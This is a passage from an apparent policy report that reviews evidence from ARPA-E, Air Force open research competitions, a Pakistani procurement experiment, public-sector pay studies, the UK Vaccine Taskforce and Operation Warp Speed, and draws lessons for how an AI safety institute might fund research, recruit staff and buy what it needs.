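Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) found that directors responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that directors had shortened or cut were also less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney interpret this as risk management, in which an agency can take on risky projects if it limits its losses on those that disappoint. That is plausible, but a cut can also damage a project that might have recovered, and the comparison does not fully separate the two explanations.

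Directors at ARPA-E serve for about three years and most projects last two or three, so many projects change director partway through. About 70 per cent did so at least once. The National Academies found no sign that these changes harmed the projects, even after allowing for each project's size, its length and the type of organisation running it. This is mildly reassuring for a body that relies on short appointments. But ARPA-E also employs technical contractors who help pass knowledge from one director to the next. Its research teams also stay in place when a director leaves, whereas the people who leave an AI safety institute may be the ones who built its tests.

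### More patents, but no clear business advantage

The studies of project selection compare ARPA-E's projects with one another, while *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compares companies the agency funded with companies it did not. It examines 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010, its first full year, within a dataset of 1,287 young American clean-technology companies. The comparison groups were companies that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, companies with grants from the Energy Department's much larger renewable energy office, and companies with neither.

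Start-ups funded by ARPA-E filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies over the next four years (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times). Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for each company's age, technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, and the result also held in a smaller sample of closely matched companies. Rejected applicants and the renewable energy office's grantees had no such advantage, so the difference is less likely to have come from the sort of company that applies to ARPA-E, or simply from having a government grant.

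But ARPA-E's start-ups were no more likely than similar companies to survive until 2019, be acquired or go public, and they did not clearly raise more venture capital. They did better on all of these measures than the applicants ARPA-E rejected, though those applicants were an unusually weak group, raising venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of other clean-technology companies.

The two sets of results differ partly because patents come early and ARPA-E can influence them directly. The agency celebrates patents, and its directors can encourage a company to file them while they still control its funding. A business needs customers and much more capital than a patent does. Over half the companies in the dataset were manufacturers, and ARPA-E could pay for their inventions but not their factories. Investors had largely abandoned clean technology after disappointing returns in the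 late 2000s. A new battery also has to compete with established products on price, while many of its environmental benefits go to people who aren't paying for it.

ARPA-E may also have attracted companies with riskier or more expensive plans. If so, its support could have helped them catch up with ordinary clean-technology companies but not overtake them. The rejected applicants' poor results fit this explanation, but they could also mean that ARPA-E's staff were good at spotting weak companies.

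Part of the difference may be an artifact of the small sample. Venture capital is very unevenly distributed, and 25 companies are too few to estimate its average well. In the matched sample, the estimate for ARPA-E's start-ups ranges from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount that similar companies raised. A doubling, like the one for patents, is well within that range, so Goldstein and colleagues call the business result tentative. An ARPA-E spokesperson complained to Physics Today that the study had left out start-ups that grew out of university research with the agency's support. Including them might change the conclusion about ARPA-E's total effect, but not the results for the 25 companies.

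The start-up study is another reason not to judge an AI safety institute's influence by how many evaluations it produces. An institute can produce more evaluations by hiring more testers, just as ARPA-E can get more patents by asking for them. Goldstein also cautioned in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study that ARPA was "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that nothing suggested it would work well as a general science fund.

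### Letting companies propose the technology

The US Air Force has run an unusually good test of open competitions for research contracts. In its traditional competitions for small companies, run through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, it asks for something very specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology that it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2025) compared the two.

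The winners were probably better companies to begin with, so simply comparing them with the losers would be misleading. Howell and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity design. Three evaluators scored each application separately, and the Air Force added up the scores and funded applications from the highest total down until the money ran out. If it could afford ten awards, the companies in tenth and eleventh place would have been nearly equal in quality, but only one of them would have got a contract. If companies just above the cutoff later do much better than companies just below it, the contract is probably the reason.

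The method fails if someone can lift a favoured company's score above the cutoff for winning. Howell and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of applications just above the cutoff, and companies on either side had similar histories of patents, investment and government work. An individual evaluator would also have struggled to rig the result, because the evaluators often disagreed. In 81 per cent of cases, a losing company scored higher than some winner, or a winning company scored lower than some loser, on at least one of the three scores.

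The main sample consisted of 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a contract. Howell and colleagues followed them until early 2023. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting a later military contract outside the small business programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 17 per cent. It raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points, compared with an average of about 7 per cent, and the chance of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a traditional competition had no positive effect on any of these. It did raise the chance of winning further small business contracts, which policymakers regard as a fault because some companies depend on these contracts without selling a product.

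The result is more striking because the open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the traditional competitions.

Openness attracted younger companies with fewer defence contracts, so Howell and colleagues tested whether the Air Force had simply found better applicants. The effect was no larger among young or small companies, and it was also present among companies that had previously applied to the traditional competitions. When a traditional topic happened to be vaguer than usual, winning it did lead to more patents. These checks make a good case that openness itself helped, but they are less secure than the main results. The Air Force did not assign companies to open or traditional competitions at random, and the programmes differed in other ways, such as the number of winners. Rathje also worked for the Air Force.

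Howell and colleagues suggest that the open competitions worked because companies knew about useful technologies that the Air Force had never heard of. An AI safety institute is in a similar position when it pays for outside research. If it asks for a particular test, it will get only what its staff have already thought of. It could instead describe a risk and let researchers propose ways to measure it. ARPA-E's directors do something close to this when they set a technical target and fund several rival routes to it. The Air Force's open competitions went further and let applicants choose the target too.

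The effect would probably not be as large for an AI safety institute. A small Air Force contract can lead to a very large one, and investors know this. Anduril, a defence start-up that already had venture capital, won its first government contract in an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. No AI safety institute can offer anything comparable. But an earlier study by Howell found strong positive effects from Energy Department grants, which carry no such promise of later orders. Those grants also had relatively open topics, so a big customer may help but not be essential.

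Both kinds of competition in the study had the same evaluation and award process, but they differed in who chose the technology. The results are therefore not evidence that freedom from procurement rules, through more flexible contracts such as other transaction agreements, produces better research.

### Freedom to buy without permission

An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, provides better evidence about purchasing rules, though it covered only everyday supplies, such as stationery. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government and about 600 officials who bought these supplies for public offices. Before the experiment, the officials needed government auditors to approve most of their spending.

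Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned the officials to four groups. The first got more autonomy, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that auditors could demand. The second could earn bonuses for getting good value, the third got both changes, and the fourth carried on as before. This design lets researchers separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of bonuses, which governments usually introduce together when they reform an agency.

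Autonomy alone reduced the prices that officials paid by about 9 per cent, with no loss of quality, while bonuses had little effect on average. The results depended on how quickly auditors gave approval. Autonomy saved the most money where auditors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, and bonuses worked only where auditors were prompt. This makes sense, since an official waiting for a signature can't do much to earn a bonus, and one who already gets quick approval gains little from not needing it.

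An institute that wants more freedom from its parent department should therefore start by finding out where its purchases are delayed. A higher spending limit may help more than any bonus scheme if approval for computing power takes months, but more freedom will make little difference if approval takes a day. In Punjab, officials given more freedom spent money more carefully on average, although the common objection to such freedom is that officials will waste or steal the money.

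The 9 per cent figure itself is of little use to an institute. Researchers can compare prices for reams of paper, but a new tool for testing AI models may have only one supplier and no market price. The institute would also care more about time than price, because a test that starts after a model's release has lost much of its value, even if the institute bought the computers cheaply. The risks of favouritism also differ when a few experts place large orders with companies they know personally, rather than hundreds of officials buying stationery.

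### Higher pay and better applicants

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) tested whether higher pay attracts better public servants. A Mexican government programme recruited at 106 sites to fill 350 posts for community development workers, mostly in poor areas. Some sites, chosen at random, advertised a salary of 5,000 pesos a month and the rest advertised 3,750. Applicants did not choose between the two offers, so differences between the groups of applicants should reflect the salary.

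The higher salary attracted people who did better on an intelligence test and had earned more in their previous jobs. Dal Bó and colleagues also tested applicants' motivation and found no sign that higher pay attracted people who cared only about money, a common worry about public service salaries. The higher salary raised the share of people who accepted a job offer by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 43 per cent. The study did not measure how well the recruits then did the job.

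Later experiments in other countries had conflicting results on motivation. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what potential applicants in Uganda expected to earn as community health promoters. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged some of the most public-spirited people from applying. Public-spirited recruits tended to stay longer and perform better. The job was new, so people knew little about it and seem to have taken high pay as a sign that it did less good for the community.

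*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Zambia in which advertisements for a new health post stressed either career prospects or service to the community. The career advertisements attracted less public-spirited applicants overall, but the most talented of them, whom the government hired, were just as public-spirited as their counterparts. These recruits did better work, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25 per cent compared with areas served by the other recruits. The experiment is more informative about performance than the Mexican one because it followed recruits through to results, though it varied career prospects and not pay.

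These findings support paying more when an institute struggles to recruit, especially if it then selects carefully among the applicants, but they don't show how much more. The higher Mexican salary was a third above the lower one, and both were already good wages for the area. An institute competing with AI companies may face a much larger gap, and a raise that still leaves its offer well below theirs might persuade very few people. The institute might also recruit from a few hundred suitable people who already know one another, in which case calling candidates would matter more than advertising the job.

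ARPA-E's experience suggests what else might attract recruits. Directors told the National Academies that they joined for the chance to work on truly new technology, budgets that let them support about 20 projects at once, and a fixed term that pushed them to achieve something quickly. These accounts come only from people who took the job, so they do not show how many others turned it down over pay. An AI safety institute can offer interesting work, short terms and perhaps access to several companies' unreleased models, but it has no large research budget for recruits to spend. The Zambian result gives some reason to advertise the career benefits openly, although in AI the obvious next job may be at one of the companies whose models the recruit has been testing.

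### Leadership and access

None of these studies tests whether a leader made an agency more effective. A National Academies committee named the technical and leadership skills of ARPA-E's director as one of the agency's three defining features, and staff said they needed a director who could argue about the science and would trust their recommendations. This evidence comes from interviews and earlier research on innovative organisations. ARPA-E has had only a few directors, and the committee did not compare the agency's results under each one. It wrote that such features do not ensure success and that an agency without them will not necessarily fail.

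Access to industry is even further from what the researchers studied. The companies in the ARPA-E and Air Force studies had applied to the government for money, and the suppliers in Punjab wanted to make a sale. No researcher observed what happens when officials ask a company for access to an unreleased product and the company is free to refuse. An experiment on this would be hard to run, because only a few companies build frontier models and each would know how the institute was treating the others.

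## Official reviews of the UK Vaccine Taskforce

The UK Vaccine Taskforce depended on its leadership and its access to industry, the two features that the statistical studies and experiments did not test. Several official bodies have reviewed how the taskforce worked. One of them also reviewed the government's purchases of protective equipment in the same months, which were similarly free from ordinary purchasing rules but had far worse results.

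### What the taskforce did in 2020

Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, set up the taskforce in April 2020 as a temporary unit inside the business department. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the government worried that civil servants alone did not know enough to secure a vaccine quickly. One of the taskforce's expert advisers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it seemed at first in danger of becoming a "talking shop".

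In May the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, appointed Kate Bingham, from the venture capital firm SV Health Investors, as chair for six months. She reported directly to Johnson and was not accountable to the business or health departments. In her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she described her job as setting the strategy and building the team. Civil servants made the deals, and ministers made the large spending decisions.

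By December the taskforce had the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff, about 80 of them from outside the civil service. Bingham's deputy, Clive Dix, had run biotechnology companies, and her manufacturing adviser had been a senior vice president at the drug company GSK. They worked alongside officials, military staff and the deputy chief medical officer. The lead negotiators came from elsewhere in government, so the taskforce did not rely on industry for every skill.

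The team started with about 190 vaccines in development around the world. It dropped those that could not begin clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50, and then cut the list to 23 based on each vaccine's likely effect on the immune system and whether its developer could deliver what it promised. Twelve of these went first through detailed checks of their trial data and manufacturing plans. The checks depended on the companies' cooperation, and a few companies never answered requests for data, even though the department had billions of pounds to spend.

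By mid-November the taskforce had at least outline agreements for seven vaccines of four types. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna used mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus. Oxford-AstraZeneca and Janssen delivered similar instructions inside a modified, harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi-GSK used proteins, and Valneva used inactivated whole virus. No mRNA vaccine had ever been approved, whereas vaccines based on proteins or inactivated virus had proven safety records but would take longer to reach approval.

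The government committed money before it knew whether any of the vaccines worked. In the five full contracts it had signed by 8 December 2020, it agreed to pay £914 million upfront, which the companies used to run trials and start manufacturing. If their vaccines were not approved, one company would refund all of its upfront payment, two would refund part, and two would keep the money. The government also accepted some of the companies' legal liabilities, without a cap in four of the five contracts. In return, four of the companies gave Britain some priority over other buyers.

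The UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) explained in its end-of-year report that it could not use competitive tendering because each supplier had a monopoly on its own vaccine. Britain was also a smaller customer than the United States or the European Union, so it offered companies help as well as money. The taskforce and the health service created a national register of people willing to join clinical trials, which had over 360,000 names by December. Novavax filled a large trial in two months. An AI safety institute cannot place a billion-pound order, but it could also offer companies something they find hard to get elsewhere.

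The last step was approval. The business department's investment committee normally took four weeks to consider a proposal, but took seven to nine days for the taskforce's. The largest proposals then went to a new panel of four ministers, from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, who could settle a deal in one meeting. They had met six times by 8 December and approved every vaccine contract. Officials still had to write a full business case for each one, so the government sped up approval without removing the check. That was sensible if delay was the check's main drawback, as it was for many of the officials in the Punjab purchasing experiment.

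In September, the Treasury also raised the department's own spending limit from £70 million to £150 million per investment. By then the taskforce already had outline agreements for at least five of the seven vaccines, so the higher limit cannot explain the early deals.

### The arithmetic of a portfolio

Buying several unproven vaccines raises the chance that at least one will work. If a government backs n candidates that succeed or fail independently, each with probability p of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With six candidates and a 20 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one working vaccine is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single candidate.

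The taskforce was more pessimistic than this. Its business case gave each vaccine only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of success, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). At those odds, the chance that at least one of seven independent candidates succeeds is 30 to 52 per cent. The twelve vaccines that the department first planned to buy would have raised that to between 46 and 72 per cent.

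But vaccines against the same virus do not fail independently. In 2020 it was reasonable to worry that no vaccine could work against COVID-19, since decades of research had failed to produce one for HIV. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance of this, and that each of the six candidates had a 40 per cent chance of success if a vaccine was possible. Each would still have a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would fall from 74 to about 48 per cent.

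According to the UK government's review, the taskforce wanted several types of vaccine and did not want to favour one technology. This reduced the risk that they would all fail for the same reason. A flaw in mRNA technology could have ruined both the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines but would not have affected Valneva's. Variety would have helped much less if the virus itself had been hard to vaccinate against.

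All seven vaccines eventually won British approval, the last in December 2022. With an independent 10 per cent chance for each, the odds against this would have been about ten million to one. That 10 per cent estimate was probably too low for candidates that had already passed the taskforce's checks. The successes were probably also linked, because a virus that one vaccine works against is likely to be vulnerable to others.

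Buying many vaccines protected Britain against relying on a slow one, even though only three supplied almost all of the doses it had used by September 2022. The Pfizer vaccine won approval in December 2020 and Valneva's not until April 2022, so a government that had backed only Valneva's would have waited over a year longer. This protection was also cheap. The taskforce estimated that the pandemic cost the British economy £20.8 billion a month in 2020, so the £914 million in upfront payments equalled less than two days of lost output.

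A body that only tests products has no equivalent to this portfolio. One good vaccine can protect a country even if the other six fail, but one safe AI model does not make the others less dangerous. If an AI safety institute has an 80 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in each of six models, and the chances are independent, it has only a 26 per cent chance of finding all six flaws. Each additional model lowers that chance. An institute can still use a portfolio in its research by paying several teams to try different ways of measuring the same risk, because one good method may be enough.

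### The reviewers and their evidence

The Covid-19 Inquiry has the strongest powers of any of the reviewers, since it can demand documents and take evidence under oath. It divides its work into modules, and *Module 4 Report* (2026) deals with vaccines and drug treatments. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, published it on 16 April. The report covers the whole effort across the four nations of the UK, from laboratory research to injections, so the taskforce is only part of its subject.

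Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* attributes the success of the vaccines to six things. Two concern the design of the programme: the "excellent work" of the temporary taskforces, the Vaccine Taskforce in particular, and the government's willingness to fund development at risk. The others are decades of earlier research, Britain's scientific and clinical infrastructure, existing networks of vaccine experts, and the innovative approach of the medicines regulator. Hallett wants the government to plan for specialist taskforces and at-risk funding in the next pandemic. This is a strong endorsement of both, but she does not say how much each of the six causes contributed, so the statement does not show how well Britain would have done if one had been missing.

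The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, published its investigation in December 2020. Its staff followed the programme as it happened, up to 8 December, with access to the departments' figures and contracts, so their report is the best source on how the taskforce operated. They chose not to judge the safety of the vaccines or the taskforce's value for money, so the report does not prove that the money was well spent.

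The auditors recorded some weaknesses that are often missing from later praise. The department paid more per vaccine than the £294 million it had first estimated. It did not score the candidates on a common scale, which made its selection decisions harder to compare. Officials explained that ministers had to decide as information arrived, and could not compare different types of vaccine side by side.

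The taskforce was also slow to involve the people who would have to give the injections. Public Health England, which helped run the country's other vaccination programmes, complained that the taskforce's senior boards lacked experience of running such programmes. Neither Public Health England nor the health service in England had regular senior representation on the programme board until September 2020. By August, three health bodies had each set up a separate board to plan the rollout. The National Audit Office does not say that this delayed the first injections, and a small group of experts may well decide faster without the health bodies. But some vaccines are harder to give than others. The Pfizer vaccine, for example, needed storage below −60°C and came in packs of 975 doses.

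*Coronavirus* (2021), a joint report by two House of Commons committees, covered the taskforce. Vaccines were one of its six subjects, along with lockdowns, testing and care homes, so the MPs could compare the vaccine programme with less successful parts of the pandemic response. They called the programme "one of the most successful and effective initiatives" in the history of British science and public administration. But they also described the country's scientific base as "foundational" to that success, according to Research Professional News' *Select committees attribute success of vaccination to R&D investment*.

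The taskforce's end-of-year report is a less independent source. Sir Richard Sykes, a former chief executive of the drug company Glaxo Wellcome, wrote its introduction. Bingham had asked him in June to review the taskforce's strategy, and he later became the taskforce's chair. Sykes thought it "inconceivable" that the taskforce could have secured its vaccines without a ring-fenced budget and a dedicated route to ministers. People who worked inside a system are well placed to say what delayed them, but no better placed than anyone else to judge what would have happened under a different system.

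### How much the taskforce added

The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine is the weakest evidence for the taskforce's contribution. The government had supported Oxford's vaccine technology since 2016 and its Covid vaccine since March 2020. The BioIndustry Association, a trade body, had begun to organise manufacturing in February. AstraZeneca and Oxford announced their partnership on 30 April, when the taskforce was a few weeks old and Bingham had not yet joined, and their agreement already provided for supply to Britain. The taskforce later signed the full contract and helped expand production. One factory it equipped made about 76 million doses. But Britain would probably have had this vaccine without the taskforce. The vaccine accounted for about a third of the 150 million doses the country had used by September 2022.

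The case is better for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Britain reached its agreement on 20 July 2020, two days before the United States and nearly four months before the European Union. No British research programme made this vaccine an obvious choice, and its technology was unproven. The taskforce was slower to sign with Moderna, which the United States, Canada and Israel had all done by mid-August. Sykes defended the order of priority, arguing that Moderna's doses would reach Britain up to four months after Pfizer's. That sounds like the kind of judgement the government had hired outside experts to make.

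Britain needed regulatory approval as well as an early contract to start vaccinating first. The medicines regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and the first patient received it six days later. The rest of the rollout depended on the health service, which had vaccinated two-thirds of adults in England by 19 July 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The roll out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England*. When the Inquiry's report came out, the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer (2026), credited the life sciences sector, the universal health service and its staff.

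Hallett cites an estimate that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 and over in England by March 2023. The taskforce deserves credit for only part of this total, because Britain would have obtained some vaccines without it, but later or in smaller quantities.

Without a taskforce, ordinary officials would presumably have negotiated with the vaccine companies themselves, perhaps a few months more slowly. COVAX, an international scheme through which countries bought vaccines together, gives some idea of how Britain might have fared without its own contracts, so comparing the taskforce with COVAX probably overstates its benefit. Britain joined COVAX as a backup and took up its offer of Pfizer vaccine, but received only about half a million doses, in June 2021, when Britain's own contracts had already been supplying the health service for six months.

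Britain's search for Covid drugs may be a closer comparison, since it took place under the same ministers. In its closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one party argued that the drugs programme was slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme, and that it failed people whose weak immune systems kept them from benefiting from vaccines. This was advocacy, not a finding. Hallett counts among the pandemic's successes the discovery that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped Covid patients. The two programmes also faced different scientific problems, so even a large gap in performance would not be clear evidence about their design.

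### The same freedom with protective equipment

In the first months of the pandemic, British hospitals and care homes ran short of personal protective equipment, such as masks, gloves and gowns. Officials bought it in a hurry and without the usual competition. Hallett's *Module 5 Report*, published on 14 July 2026, found that the UK's governments had spent about £14.9 billion on this equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. The report draws on over 250 witness statements, about 59,000 documents and evidence from 48 witnesses at public hearings in March 2025.

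The public had responded to an appeal for help with far more offers than officials could assess, and ministers pressed officials to handle the offers properly. Officials set up a High Priority Lane, often called the VIP lane, to pick out the most credible offers, but it tended to favour suppliers with connections to the government. Hallett found favourable treatment, but no corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award contracts.

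One chapter of the report is still secret. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, it concerns PPE Medpro, a company that a Conservative peer had introduced to the lane. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) says Hallett withheld the chapter to avoid undermining criminal investigations and will publish it when the legal restriction ends. Until then, nobody outside the Inquiry can compare its general finding on corruption with its conclusions about the company.

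Both sets of buyers worked in the same emergency, skipped competitive tendering and faced a seller's market, so none of these factors can explain why one did so much better than the other. Freedom from purchasing rules was evidently not enough to make a programme succeed, though it may have been necessary for the vaccine deals.

One difference was that the taskforce had far fewer sellers to consider than the equipment buyers did. It could list every serious vaccine developer in the world, approach the best ones and study each in detail. The equipment buyers had to sort through a huge number of offers, many from people they had never heard of, while prices rose by the day and sometimes by the hour. No small team could have examined every offer of masks as closely as an expert can examine twelve vaccines.

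The taskforce also had people who understood what they were buying. By contrast, Hallett found that the government had too few officials with experience of buying healthcare equipment in an emergency, and that they had no adequate guide to the complicated rules on its quality. An independent regulator also had to approve each vaccine before anyone used it, so a mistaken purchase would cost money but a useless vaccine was unlikely to reach patients. Staff sometimes discovered faults in protective equipment while using it, such as when their mask straps broke.

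The quantities were easier to work out for vaccines because the government knew roughly how many people it had to protect. The equipment buyers had to supply more than 58,000 places without good data on how much stock each had or how fast it was using it. Ministers could review seven vaccine deals one by one, but Hallett found that the equipment programme lacked adequate processes to control spending.

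Britain also entered the pandemic with strong vaccine research, but much of its stockpile of protective equipment had expired. Nurses needed gowns immediately, whereas the taskforce was ordering products that would not be ready for months. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered, but the differences suggest that an expert team might have bought better equipment but would still have struggled with the missing data and the urgency.

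The taskforce also knowingly ordered more than the country could use, in case some vaccines failed. Its seven agreements covered 357 million doses, enough for more than twice the population. When the first vaccines worked, the government cancelled the Valneva order, cut two others and donated surplus doses abroad. Buying some of the protective equipment that went unused was also a reasonable precaution, given what a shortage would have meant, but the waste is harder to defend where buyers did not know what they already had.

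An AI safety institute's purchases are likely to resemble the vaccine deals more than the equipment ones, because its staff can judge a testing tool or a research proposal themselves. But the field is small, so they will often know the seller, and such connections made the High Priority Lane unfair. The taskforce's example does not fully show how to solve this problem, because the taskforce left no common scores that outsiders could use to check its choices.

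### Experts with interests in the industry

Almost anyone who knew enough about vaccines to run the taskforce was likely to have ties to the companies making them. In the UK Vaccine Taskforce's end-of-year report, Bingham thanked her investment firm and her investors for letting her take on the temporary role. Dix told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he was the executive chairman of a drug discovery company, and that Bingham had backed him to lead two biotechnology companies. The steering group included the head of the BioIndustry Association, whose job was to promote the industry. Its manufacturing adviser came from GSK, a partner in one of the vaccines Britain ordered.

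By December 2020, 38 people in the taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest. Such conflicts might lead an adviser to favour a company in which they had a stake, or to use confidential data to make money later. When the Public Accounts Committee (2021) questioned Bingham and senior officials in January 2021, its chair praised the achievement but said there had been "a lot of challenges" in the procurement process.

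In response to concerns about conflicts of interest, the department said that it already had checks in place, and that its personnel staff and the taskforce's managers shared a register of interests every week. Bingham replied that the taskforce recommended vaccines, but ministers decided which to buy and officials handled the procurement. This arrangement roughly fits Evans's concept of embedded autonomy, since the taskforce had the industry knowledge and the ministerial panel had the independence.

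The second defence is stronger, because a register shows who has an interest but not whether that person stayed out of a decision. But the ministers had no comparable expertise. They had approved every vaccine contract by December, so we cannot tell from their record whether they would have noticed a biased recommendation. A senior official was responsible for the taskforce's performance, but the department settled the details of that role only in November 2020, when most of the deals were done.

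The National Audit Office reported no case in which a private interest had changed a purchase. The taskforce's results were also good enough that most critics lost interest in how it had made its choices. A body with less visible successes would need better records to defend itself. This applies to AISI, which recruits from companies whose models it tests.

### What remained after the emergency

Johnson had asked the taskforce to prepare Britain for future pandemics as well as to buy Covid-19 vaccines. In its end-of-year report, the taskforce presented a new vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire as a permanent facility that could produce 70 million doses within six months of a crisis. The government put £93 million into the centre in 2020 and another £48 million in March 2021. In April 2022 the centre's board decided to sell it to Catalent, a multinational manufacturer.

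A second factory, in Essex, cost £127 million and never made a Covid vaccine. It became a centre for cell and gene therapies. The government had wanted these sites as insurance in case it could not get enough doses elsewhere, so they were not a mistake just because it did not need them in 2021. But selling a site meant to protect the country in the next pandemic is harder to reconcile with the original goal. In 2022 the government agreed that Moderna would build a research and manufacturing centre in Britain, which gives the country mRNA production but leaves a company in control of the plant.

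The taskforce became a joint unit of the business and health departments in August 2021 and closed in September 2022. Responsibility for supplying vaccines passed to the UK Health Security Agency, and the manufacturing programme went to the Office for Life Sciences, a joint unit of two departments. But according to The BMJ, Jenny Harries, the head of the Health Security Agency, told MPs in February 2024 that she had not previously seen the recommendations the taskforce had written for its successors.

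The BMJ also described a proposal for a national vaccine agency to cover manufacturing and supply chains and help maintain the taskforce's legacy. In 2026, Hallett recommended a smaller body, a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs. She warned that Britain must not allow the capability it had when the pandemic began "to wither".

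## Official audits of Operation Warp Speed

The federal government announced Operation Warp Speed, the American counterpart of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, on 15 May 2020. Its goal, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, was to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the programme several times. Congressional investigators also looked into its worst failure, at a vaccine factory in Baltimore.

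### How the programme worked

The health and defence departments ran the programme together. Moncef Slaoui, a scientist who had led GSK's vaccine business, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, an army logistics commander, ran its operations. Health officials worked with the companies on clinical trials, while the military handled planning, logistics and much of the contracting. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reports that officials said the programme had needed both kinds of expertise. But at first, two vaccine companies had to give the same information to several agencies and were unsure who in government made the decisions.

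The programme backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies: mRNA, modified harmless viruses, and purified proteins. It sought vaccines with promising early data that could enter large trials between July and November 2020. Each company also had to show that it could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

Between March and November 2020 the US government signed deals worth about $12.8 billion to develop, make or buy the first 600 million vaccine doses. It had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, and the news site Rappler put the total at more than $30 billion by January 2022. Because the government carried much of the financial risk, companies could start large-scale production before their trials had finished.

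Officials could not buy supplies that had run out, so they also used the Defense Production Act, which lets federal agencies require a supplier to fill their orders ahead of others. By December 2020, they had given this priority to 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department helped foreign technicians get visas quickly.

### Contracts outside the usual rules

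Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on matters such as competition, accounting and intellectual property. Other transaction agreements are exempt, so officials and companies can negotiate their own terms for payment, data ownership and ending the deal. Agencies need specific permission from Congress to use them. These agreements appeal to companies that rarely sell to the government and do not want to set up a special accounting system or risk losing rights to their inventions. Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, signed one with the army to work on a wearable device for detecting Covid.

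GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion through these agreements by March 2021, including $8.9 billion for vaccines. This was about 23 per cent of the departments' Covid contracting, whereas such agreements made up 2 per cent of their total contracting in 2019.

Officials said they used the agreements mainly for speed. Six of the vaccine agreements took a median of 54 days from request for proposals to award. However, GAO had found a median of nearly ten months for 11 of the Pentagon's earlier prototype agreements, slightly longer than for a sample of 129 ordinary weapons contracts. The samples are not closely comparable, but they make it unlikely that the exemption alone saved so much time.

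Officials also saved time by adding vaccine projects to existing agreements and letting some companies start work before settling the total cost. A pandemic law let the army's senior purchasing official approve deals that would normally have gone to an under secretary of defence. It also let the Pentagon notify Congress after signing a deal, instead of 30 days before.

Moderna's vaccine is further evidence that the exemption was not essential. The government paid Moderna $5.3 billion through ordinary contracts, and the vaccine received emergency authorisation only a week after Pfizer's.

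The exemption can leave the government without standard contract terms and the oversight that comes with them. It was also harder for the public to see where the money went. The departments did not correctly label at least $1.6 billion of the agreements in the federal purchasing database. The database also showed $7.2 billion going to Advanced Technology International, a firm that manages groups of contractors, but the firm kept about 0.12 per cent and nearly all the rest went to five drug companies. The firm also helped officials with tasks closely related to awarding contracts, and neither the defence nor the health department had a policy for managing the risk that it might influence their decisions.

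According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021), the Pentagon objected to paying for changes to the database because it thought it was unlikely to use these agreements in future emergencies. GAO disagreed with this prediction, and it is a strange one, since Pentagon officials had just praised the agreements for their speed.

The auditors corrected the purchasing data themselves and studied 15 agreements in detail, including all seven for vaccines. These agreements covered 81 per cent of the money, so the audit is strong evidence of who received it. The evidence that the agreements saved time is weaker, because much of it comes from the officials who chose to use them.

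### Faster trials and slower production

GAO auditors asked all six companies how far their vaccines had progressed on the health department's nine-level scale of technical maturity (*Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). They checked the answers against documents and interviews, but for four companies they had to rely partly on what the company told them.

The companies mostly followed the normal steps of vaccine development but ran several at once. One took three weeks to review its mid-stage trial data before starting the final stage, instead of the usual six months. At least half began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying on data from earlier vaccines of the same type or running the animal studies alongside the trials. All six still collected safety data from a small number of people before starting large trials. The first two vaccines were about 95 per cent effective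 and received authorisation less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus.

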